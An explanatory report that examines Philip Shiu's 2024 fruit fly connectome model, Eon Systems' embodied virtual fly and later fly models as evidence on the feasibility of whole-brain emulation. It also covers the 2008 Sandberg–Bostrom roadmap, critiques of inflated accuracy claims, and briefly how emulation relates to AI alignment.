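# Philip Shiu's fly brain model as evidence about whole-brain emulation and AI safety

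## The 2008 roadmap and what it means to emulate a brain

In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues published a working computer model of the adult fruit fly's brain, built from a map of its wiring. Some people cite it as an early sign that whole-brain emulation is possible. A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces what a particular brain does by carrying out the same internal processes. An emulated human brain would be a kind of advanced AI, perhaps safer than the systems that companies now design and train from scratch.

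Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns alignment, or whether an AI system pursues what people want or value. Training can give a system aims its makers never intended, while a copy of a human brain would presumably start with human ones. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, gives the simplest version of this idea, that brain emulations would be aligned with humans "simply by being based directly on human brains". Shiu suggested more tentatively in *Towards Embodied, Whole Brain Emulations*, a talk from May 2026, that emulating animals "may be a path towards aligned AI".

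Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron holds a voltage across its outer membrane, and signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre. Some of the fly's sensory neurons fire once or twice a second without stimulation, while others fire more than 200 times a second when stimulated. Neurons pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which either excites the receiving cell, moving it towards firing, or inhibits it, moving it away from firing. A fruit fly's brain has roughly 130,000 to 140,000 neurons, and a human's has about a hundred billion.

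A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers usually cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope, and trace the cells from one slice to the next. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the images show shapes and contacts well but very little chemistry. For example, the images do not show which ion channels a neuron has. These are pores in its membrane that govern how it responds to input. A connectome also leaves out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons in a living brain respond, often slowly and over a wide area. Nor does it capture plasticity, the lasting changes in connections or neurons that learning and memory depend on.

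### The plan

Most technical discussion of copying brains still starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap they wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute after a two-day workshop there in May 2007. Fifteen years later, the Foresight Institute organisers knew of no comparable assessment since.

The proposal is to scan the structure of a particular brain and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The appeal is that copying a brain might take much less understanding than designing one. A team would need a database of the brain's small parts and the rules for how each part changes over time. It would not need to know why a patch of cortex is laid out as it is, or how the parts produce intelligence. If synchronised rhythms of firing turn out to matter for perception, for example, a correct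 model of the neurons would produce them even if nobody had deliberately included them. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a team would still need some understanding of function, if only to tell which data matter and to test the result.

The work has three stages. The first is scanning. The roadmap concentrates on destructive scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain, slice it and image the slices, because this is technically the simplest route. The workshop's participants broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest fibres. The second stage is interpretation, in which software corrects distortions in the images, traces each cell, finds the synapses, sorts neurons into types and estimates the numbers the model needs, such as how strongly one cell affects another. Nobody knew in 2008 how many of those numbers could be estimated from shape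 alone, and Sandberg and Bostrom list this among the main uncertainties. In the last stage, a computer runs the model with enough of a simulated body and surroundings to supply sensations and carry out movements.

The plan depends on several assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, or any part that isn't must make no difference to behaviour. Scientists must understand the smallest parts of the model well enough to imitate them, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the whole model. The model of the body can be cruder than the model of the brain. Physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts, is convenient, but Sandberg and Bostrom do not think the plan requires it.

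The assumption most open to doubt in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* is scale separation, the idea that there is a level of detail between atoms and the whole brain below which a model can replace the particulars with a summary. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up and fades without following each atom, but to get the large movements of a turbulent fluid right, they have to compute the small ones too. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. One could still build useful models of particular brain phenomena, but none would reproduce the causal structure of the whole brain.

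### How much detail

In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom organise the question of where the cut-off lies using a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. From level 4 downwards, each level includes the detail of the one above and adds finer detail. The last column gives their estimate of the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second).

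| Level | What the model represents | FLOPS for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons, and synapses that change with use | 10¹⁸ |
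| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents, voltages, state of modulation | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they sit | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
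| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

In an informal poll, participants generally chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought a first emulation might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that a full account of what neurons compute would probably take level 6 or finer. The poll collected opinions from people already interested enough to attend, and no experiment supported the result.

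Level 4 is the home of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the type that Shiu's fly model uses. It treats the membrane as a simple electrical circuit. Incoming current raises the voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value, and on reaching a fixed threshold the model neuron fires and resets. Between spikes a single equation governs it:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here u is the voltage, u_rest its resting value, I the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a constant that sets how fast the charge leaks away. According to figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected, updating such a neuron takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels of level 5, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

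Models that need less computation leave out more biology. Sandberg and Bostrom judged how likely each of a list of complications was to matter. They rated short-term changes in synapses as "very likely" to be necessary for emulation, along with undiscovered neuromodulators and ion channels. They thought that modelling all the modulatory interactions was "probably crucial", since these affect mood, learning and perception. They rated glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as only a possible requirement, and considered quantum computation in the brain very unlikely to matter.

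The roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain at level 4 would take 10¹⁸ FLOPS, based on 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections updated a thousand times a second. Its table also lists ten operations per update, which would make the product 10¹⁹, but the figures are meant only as orders of magnitude, and by the roadmap's estimate a further factor of ten would delay the dates by about five years. A computer that powerful would sell for $1 million in 2019 if the price trend for supercomputers held, or in 2042 on the slower trend for ordinary machines. Level 5 would take 10²² FLOPS, and the corresponding dates are 2033 and 2068. The roadmap roughly concludes that, if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

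Computers are now fast enough for level 4, but not for level 5, which needs 10²² FLOPS. The fastest supercomputer on TOP500's November list, LineShine in Shenzhen, ran at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS on the standard test (TOP500, 2026), and level 5 needs about 4,500 times as much. Nobody sells an exascale computer for $1 million, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. On the roadmap's slower trend, a project with $1 billion to spend could have had a level 4 computer in about 2023, and on its faster trend in 2008, so the slower trend has been more accurate.

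Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to be limited by computing power and by money for large scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between chips now constrain large brain models more than arithmetic does, and that a shortage of biological data is a more fundamental constraint still. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that if computing power were the last obstacle to be overcome, the public would see emulations of increasingly complex animals appear over the years. If the last obstacle is instead the interpretation of scans or the modelling of neurons, the necessary hardware will already exist, and the step from simple animals to complex ones could be quick.

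### What would count as success

A model's level of detail does not determine whether it works, and the roadmap measures success on a separate scale. The lowest levels of that scale are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them, none of which is an emulation. The first level that counts as an emulation is a model that produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of sleep or waking.

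The next level is the species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species and can learn as its members do. An individual emulation must also resemble one particular brain's activity more closely than any other's, and keep most of that brain's memories and skills. A generic human emulation could learn a language or a trade without having any particular person's memories. For animals, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that someone familiar with the original should be able to recognise it in the copy. This may be plausible even for insects, since genetically identical flies differ in stable ways, with some preferring to turn left and others right for days on end. The scale goes on to emulations that could fill a person's social role, have conscious experience, or count as the same person, but the roadmap mostly leaves these aside as too poorly understood to test.

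The roadmap's milestones for small animals follow the same division. An "organism simulation" models a whole organism using general data about its species, and Sandberg and Bostrom said explicitly that it would not be a true emulation. A partial brain emulation copies one subsystem, such as a retina, from a scan of an actual brain. The invertebrate milestone is an emulated snail or insect "with learning". The proposed test is to train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the copy still has the trained response. Sandberg and Bostrom named fruit flies among the promising candidates, thought that the computers of 2008 could already handle a fly's brain, and saw no obstacle to trying.

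### Simulation and emulation

The distinction between an organism simulation and a true emulation comes from computer science. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. The roadmap also defines the two terms more strictly in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f turns that state and the current input I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g turns the state into output. A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the brain if, given a matching start and the same inputs, its outputs stay within some tolerance of the brain's. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

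The strict version is probably impossible for real brains, even in principle. Brains are very likely chaotic, so even a tiny initial difference between a brain and its model would grow until the two diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model may still diverge from the original, but only in ways that noise could have caused.

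Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report having no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to determine how the writer's brain works, so a model can fit every page and still have different internal workings.

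The example leaves open what "at some chosen level" means. A model with accurate wiring and simple spiking neurons might reproduce the brain's causal processes at the level of spikes but miss everything that neuromodulators do. It would then emulate the spiking network but only simulate the brain. The roadmap's working definition is stricter, reserving "emulation" for models that include all the relevant properties of the original. Which properties are relevant is again the question of scale separation, and only experiments can answer it.

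Zanichelli and colleagues try to define the term more strictly. They grade models on seven features, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation, and set a minimum for calling something a brain emulation. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate; whether it is faithful depends on how well its predictions match measurements from the animal. They also reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons. Shiu, the fly model's lead author, is one of the paper's five authors and discloses a stake in the company Eon Systems. Judging the fly model by these definitions therefore means using a standard he helped write.

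## 2024: the fly brain model and how well it predicts

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) tests how much of a brain's activity follows from its wiring. Shiu and colleagues built the model from the connectome of one adult female fruit fly, gave every neuron the same simple electrical behaviour, and did not train it on any task. They then checked whether signals spread through the network as they do in living flies.

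### Building the model

The wiring came from FlyWire, a project that traced the neurons in electron microscope images of the fly's brain. Software did the first tracing, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting it, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The model includes about 50 million synapses and all 127,400 neurons that the project had corrected in the version of the data Shiu's team used.

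Each synapse in the model must also be either excitatory or inhibitory. To decide which, the team used earlier machine-learning predictions of the neurotransmitter each synapse releases, based on how it looks in the images. They made a whole neuron inhibitory if more than half of its output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and excitatory otherwise. The excitatory group includes the roughly 7 percent of neurons that seem to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which often act as neuromodulators.

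Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same constants as every other. The equation for its voltage u is the one given earlier for this type of neuron, except that a variable g, which stands for the recent input from other neurons, replaces the current term:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

Each neuron rests at −52 millivolts (mV) and fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV, a rise of 7 mV. The membrane's time constant τ is 20 milliseconds, and τ_s, which sets how fast an input fades, is 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes by an amount w, which is 0.275 mV times the number of synapses between the two neurons and is negative if the upstream neuron is inhibitory. After firing, a neuron cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

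Suppose that neuron A fires once and has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, g jumps by 27.5 mV. B's voltage starts to climb, but the input fades much faster than the membrane responds, so the voltage never gets close to 27.5 mV above rest. Solving the two equations gives

u − u_rest = (w/3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

with t in milliseconds from the jump. The rise peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 4.3 mV, and B stays silent. A lone spike would need to arrive through about 160 synapses to make B fire. Spikes in quick succession add up, though, and if A fires steadily 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough.

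The figure of 0.275 mV is the model's one free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took the other constants from earlier studies of flies, and chose this one so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a particular feeding neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. With only one number to adjust, they had little room to fit the model to the results it was meant to predict. For comparison, they cite a fly model that was trained on a task and has 734 free parameters.

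### Taste and grooming

To run an experiment, the team picks some sensory neurons, makes them fire at random moments at a chosen average rate, and records which other neurons fire over one simulated second. They repeat each run 30 times. They can also silence a neuron by deleting its output. No neuron in the model fires without a stimulus, so the chosen neurons cause all the activity.

The main test case was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through. The FlyWire map contains the whole route from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that move the proboscis. Most other movements depend on descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord that controls the body, and the map contains only part of these. The team focused on MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis's largest segment, because they could check its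 activity just by watching a fly.

Stimulating the sugar neurons at 100 Hz (100 spikes a second) activated MN9 in every run. This partly reflects tuning, because the team had set the free parameter to make MN9 respond to exactly this stimulus. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping their overall distribution, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This shows that the response depends on the particular wiring, although random wiring is a weak baseline.

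Better evidence comes from the neurons between the sugar sensors and MN9. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding movements. All ten responded in the model, which is very unlikely to be luck because even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. The model also correctly predicted whether stimulating each type would activate MN9 for eight of the ten. It did less well at identifying which neurons feeding depends on. A real fly can't respond normally to sugar without five of the ten types, but silencing each of these five in the model cut MN9's firing by more than a fifth in only three cases.

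These results were already known when the team built the model, but it also made new predictions, including one about a group of taste neurons named after a receptor they carry, Ir94e. Previous work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model they inhibited MN9, but unlike the bitter-sensing neurons, they could not cancel a strong sugar signal even when strongly active. The team tested this in flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off. Switching on the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but did not stop them responding to strong sugar water. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons stopped both responses. The model had therefore correctly predicted a previously unknown effect and its approximate strength.

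The model's predictions about water were more mixed but still good. The team silenced eleven types of neuron in thirsty flies. Five of the six types that the model predicted would matter for drinking did matter, as did one of the five that it predicted would not. In the model, sugar and water each activated just under 400 neurons, and 250 neurons responded to both. This overlap suggested that sugar neurons might help flies respond to water, which nobody had shown before. When the team silenced the sugar neurons, flies were less likely to extend the proboscis to water.

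Antennal grooming is a useful check on the model because the team had set the free parameter using feeding. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae excite a small chain of neurons that makes the fly brush its antennae with its front legs. In the model, the team stimulated 147 of these sensory neurons and searched for the neurons that drove aDN1, a descending neuron that triggers grooming. They found members of each type already known to form the chain, and almost no other neurons.

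The most informative grooming result involved two groups of touch neurons that both connect directly to the same cell in the chain, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group strongly excited the cell in the model, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both to excite it. The team then used calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow, and found the same difference in real flies. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress the cell, which may explain the difference, but the team has not tested this in flies.

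### The 91 and 95 percent figures

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions come from one large screen. The team took 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding region, switched on each type in ten flies, and watched for movement of the segment that MN9 controls. They compared each result with the model's prediction of whether MN9 would activate when the same neurons fired at 50 Hz.

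| | Proboscis segment moved | No movement |
|---|---|---|
| Model: MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| Model: MN9 silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95 percent. But most neurons in the region do not move the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. The model's results on movement are more informative: 10 of its 11 positive predictions were correct, and it found 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement. That is much better than guessing, though the model missed more than a quarter of the neurons that the screen was designed to find.

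Without the screen, the team puts the accuracy at 84 percent, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. This figure is more useful because it isn't inflated by easy negatives. But the predictions cover only a small part of the brain. At the stimulus strengths the team compared, the four tastes together activated 613 neurons, about one in 200. Nearly all the predictions are also coarse, such as whether a neuron fires or whether silencing it matters. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate.

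In March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the company Eon Systems, wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a text that Human Progress republished. The 2024 paper gives no such overall figure. The number probably comes from the screen, where 101 of 106 predictions (95 percent) were correct. If so, it measures only how well the model predicted whether single types of neuron can move one segment of the proboscis, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 87 percent.

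The model's accuracy changes only modestly when synaptic strengths change. It fell from 91 to 85 percent when the team made every synapse 30 percent weaker, and to 88 percent when they made every synapse 30 percent stronger, adjusting the sensory input to compensate in both cases. Making inhibition 50 percent stronger or weaker lowered accuracy by two or three points. The results depend more on the effect of glutamate, which can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. The team assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed the opposite, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1 to 16 percent. The model's best new prediction therefore depends on a guess about glutamate that can't be checked from the wiring diagram.

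### What it gets wrong and leaves out

Some of the errors have a clear cause. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits the neuron Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, one of the neurons that drive MN9. In a living fly, Scapula probably fires all the time, so inhibiting it would allow Roundup to fire. In the model, every neuron is silent at rest, so Scapula isn't inhibiting Roundup and activating Phantom changes nothing. The same problem should affect any circuit that works by lifting constant inhibition.

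Usnea is another type of neuron that real flies need for feeding but that the model predicts is unimportant. The team suspected that Usnea neurons signal with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that the model leaves out. They used a genetic method to reduce, in these neurons only, an enzyme that cells need to make neuropeptides, and the flies behaved as if the team had silenced the neurons altogether. This fits the suspicion, and it means that at least one of the model's errors comes from missing chemistry and can't be fixed by correcting the wiring.

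The model also has no gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, because the microscope images do not reveal them. It ignores the shapes of neurons, treats every neuron as spiking, although some do not spike, and has no slow neuromodulation. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) adds that internal state, hormones and learning are largely missing. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry, has recently mated or has learned something about the food, while the model's response varies only with random noise in the input.

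### Adding memory

Extending the model to something the original team did not test can take a lot of work, as a later project shows. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (November 2026), Asis rebuilt the model with a newer version of the FlyWire map, which has about 139,000 neurons. The rebuilt model fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the 2024 paper, partly reproduced 3, and failed to reproduce 2.

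That score is weak evidence against the original model, because Asis had dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses and reversed the signs of 44 neurons. Asis also ran five of the benchmarks on the model as Shiu's team had released it, and it passed four. It failed the fifth because one motor neuron's firing rate dipped slightly.

A fly tells odours apart because each one activates a different set of neurons in the antennal lobe, the first brain region to process smell. In Asis's model, 44 excitatory neurons there spread activity so widely that all the odours activated nearly the same neurons. Pairs of the eight odour signals activated sets of neurons that overlapped by 96 percent on average (by the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). In real flies, some of the excitation between odour channels travels through electrical links, which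 the model does not have. Asis therefore reversed the signs of the 44 neurons, making them inhibitory, and the overlap fell to 6 percent. That left too little activity further along the smell pathway, so Asis multiplied the strength of the next set of connections by eight.

Asis made further additions so that the model could learn. Flies form memories of odours in a brain region called the mushroom body. If dopamine reaches this region while the fly smells an odour, it weakens the synapses from the neurons that encode the odour onto the neurons that guide the fly's response. Asis wrote a rule that does this at 18,674 connections and left all the others fixed. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis delivered punishment by directly making 12 dopamine neurons fire.

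With all this in place, after 30 pairings of an odour with punishment, the model's approach neurons responded to that odour at 0.3 Hz instead of 11.3 Hz. The difference between the avoidance and approach neurons' firing rates shifted by about 11 Hz for the punished odour and by 1.4 Hz for another odour that Asis presented without punishment. The trained model could then learn to avoid a second odour almost as well as an untrained model could, while keeping most of the first memory.

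Asis argues that, given the additions, the learning was specific to one odour because of the wiring. That seems fair, since the learning rule does not specify which neurons respond to which odour. But other findings changed with the modelling choices. When Asis restored the weak connections, learning the second odour no longer damaged the first memory more than waiting did. Asis could not test reward learning because sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward. Christie and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026 that sugar activates most of them in the same model if each synapse has a strength of up to 0.39 mV, about 40 percent more than the original value. Asis tried similar settings and got responses from at most 17. The original value was fitted to feeding and may not suit every circuit.

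### How it compares with the standards for emulation

The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation", a fairly lenient standard. The assessments in the table follow from how Shiu's team built the model.

| Requirement | The 2024 fly model |
|---|---|
| Covers approximately all neurons | 127,400 of about 139,000, or 92 percent |
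| Uses an accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Largely met, though without gap junctions |
| Represents the diversity of cell types | Doubtful: neurons differ only in their wiring and sign |
| Uses at least point neurons, which have no internal shape | Met |
| Runs at the timescale of spikes | Met |

The 2024 model is borderline on the first requirement. It passes the full report's 90 percent threshold for a "whole brain" model, but the web version sets the threshold at 95 percent. Versions built on the newer map, such as Asis's, would meet both thresholds.

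Cell types are the bigger obstacle. On the full report's scale, a model that distinguishes only excitatory from inhibitory neurons is one step above having no cell types at all. If "diversity" means more than that distinction, the fly model is not yet a minimal brain emulation. Plasticity and neuromodulation are not among the five requirements, although the 2008 roadmap described both as likely to be essential. The fly model would be on the lowest step of the scale for each.

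The model falls further short of the criteria in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. It belongs roughly at level 4, the level of spiking networks, except that its synapses are fixed. It doesn't reach the lowest grade that the roadmap counts as emulation, because no neuron fires until someone stimulates the model. It also doesn't meet the roadmap's milestone for an emulated insect, which requires learning.

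Their category of partial brain emulation, which covers a single subsystem, fits the model better. For feeding and antennal grooming, the model turns sensation into motor commands through many of the same neurons as a fly, and it has predicted results that nobody yet knew. Most of the other neurons are in the software, but these experiments give little reason to think that they behave like a fly's.

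## 2025 and 2026: a simulated body, and the distance from flies to mice and humans

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Philip Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly whose body is connected to Shiu's brain model. The fly walks around a sandpit, stops to groom itself and eats. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote in a post, quoted by Futurism, that if a fly brain can link sensing to movement in simulation, "the question for the mouse becomes one of scale, not of kind". According to the rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly" a couple of days after the video came out.

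Wissner-Gross's argument works only if the fly problem is more or less solved and the mouse raises no new problems except size, and both conditions are doubtful.

### How the embodied fly works

Eon Systems explained the system in a technical post on 10 March. It joins Shiu's brain model to two other pieces of published research: a model of the fly's motion vision, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. The software repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds:

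1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates sugar-sensing neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a handful of output neurons. The descending neurons DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed and aDN1 triggers grooming. The motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding.
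4. Ready-made controllers convert those signals into movements of the joints. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the skill in the fly's walking comes from the controllers. They are slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly controllers, which their makers had trained to imitate real flies. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. But a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and Eon reads only a few.

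Eon's team also set by hand how strongly each stimulus should drive the sensory neurons and how far a given amount of activity in a steering neuron should turn the body. They said they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily". They fed the output of the vision model into the brain model, but it had so little effect on behaviour that they called it "decorative". Objects that loom towards the fly activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the team had not yet connected those neurons to the body.

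The technical post warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. But in March, Eon Systems' home page, *Upload the Human*, said that the fly's behaviours all emerged "from the connectome alone", with no hand-coded behaviours and no machine learning. That claim is hard to reconcile with the simulation's hand-picked mappings and trained controllers.

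### The digital sphinx

Shortly after the video came out, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues posted a preprint showing that a realistic walk proves little. They connected a virtual fly body to a simulation of the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. The body's senses fed into the worm network, and a separate artificial neural network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. They trained this second network with deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for doing better at a task. The resulting "digital sphinx", as they named it, walked like a fly.

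A worm's wiring contains no instructions for walking on six legs, so the skill must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggests swapping in a randomly connected brain as a control, to see whether the behaviour persists. Eon's post reports no such comparison.

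*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, makes a similar criticism. It argues that a body already programmed to balance and walk can turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step. The virtual world may also be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at any moment. The neural activity shown in the video comes from the vision model, which its makers trained on a task, while Shiu's model steers the body. Carboncopies wants people who build emulations to show that activity inside the model matches activity in a living fly, for example in the neurons that act as the fly's internal compass.

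Shiu mostly accepted the point. He told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

How much the sphinx undermines Eon's result depends on what Eon trained, and accounts of that differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces. Wissner-Gross wrote that the video did not show a reinforcement learning policy. Eon's post describes controllers trained by imitation and connected to the brain through hand-chosen links, while Carboncopies Foundation calls the movements hard-coded routines. Some of these accounts may differ only in wording, since researchers often use reinforcement learning to train imitation. Outsiders could not check the code that connects brain to body, because Eon had not released it when The Decoder published *Startup claims first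 full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

If Eon's account is right, the sphinx is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from the fly's gait. It is a weaker objection to drawing them from the fly's choices about when to groom or eat, because no trained translator converted the brain model's output into those commands. But Shiu's team had already tested the feeding and antennal grooming circuits in 2024, without a body.

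Aurelia Song, who founded the brain-preservation company Nectome and helped to found Eon, considers the fly work weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate. She argues that a connectome filled with crude model neurons might have produced nothing like animal behaviour, which would have suggested that some subtle chemistry was missing. That is reasonable, though nearly all of this evidence comes from the 2024 model. One critic replied that a more telling test would be to teach a living fly something difficult, scan its brain, and see whether the copy had learned it too. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed much the same test in 2008, but Eon did not attempt it. Flies share their feeding reflexes, so a generic model can reproduce them, but a learned response depends on changes in one particular brain.

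In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *See a map of the male fruit fly brain*, and more demonstrations followed. The connectome has more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026), and developers soon had it playing Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. He also found that the Beat Saber demo was overtrained on a single track and made little use of vision.

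### An untrained brain and nerve cord

In October, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) published a better test, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a model of 172,433 neurons from a map of both the brain and the nerve cord of one female fly, and kept every parameter of Shiu's model at its published value. Two fixed, untrained rules connect the network to the body. One converts smells and looming objects into firing in sensory neurons, and the other converts firing in leg motor neurons, along with a few other signals, into walking and turning.

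The team ran twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, through nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. They also ran the control Cowley had asked for, a network in which each neuron keeps the number and signs of its connections but has different partners.

| | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95 percent) |
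| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 (18 percent) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11 percent) |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 (7 percent) |

When the team replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a rotated starting position and ignored the network's output, the body reached only 2 percent of the sources. With the loop between network and body intact, flies starting from the same rotated position reached 94 percent. So the fly was responding to its surroundings, and its success depended on the real wiring.

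However, the wiring plays a smaller part in this than it seems to. The hand-written rule works out which side the smell is stronger on, and the network supplies a number that sets how strongly the fly turns towards it or away. This number is the balance between the mushroom body's approach and avoidance neurons. In a smaller arena, flies without a mushroom body never found any of the three odour sources. When the team fixed the number by hand at 1.44, close to the normal 1.41, those flies found all three every time. A constant can therefore replace the strong approach signal that the real wiring produces and the shuffled wiring does not.

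Tests without the simulated body avoid this problem. Minnick and colleagues stimulated 15 pathways with known functions and wrote down the criteria for success in advance. Seven passed outright. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least about 2 percent of their target's input synapses. One failure was the last link in the escape response, which relies partly on gap junctions in real flies. It worked once the team added a connection by hand to stand in for them.

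The sugar pathway barely passed. Sugar neurons firing at 100 Hz did not activate MN9, although Shiu's team had set their free parameter so that this stimulus would make MN9 fire strongly. At 200 Hz, MN9 fired about twice a second. The new map records far fewer synapses for some cells, which may be part of the reason. A constant fitted to one fly's map did not work well on another's.

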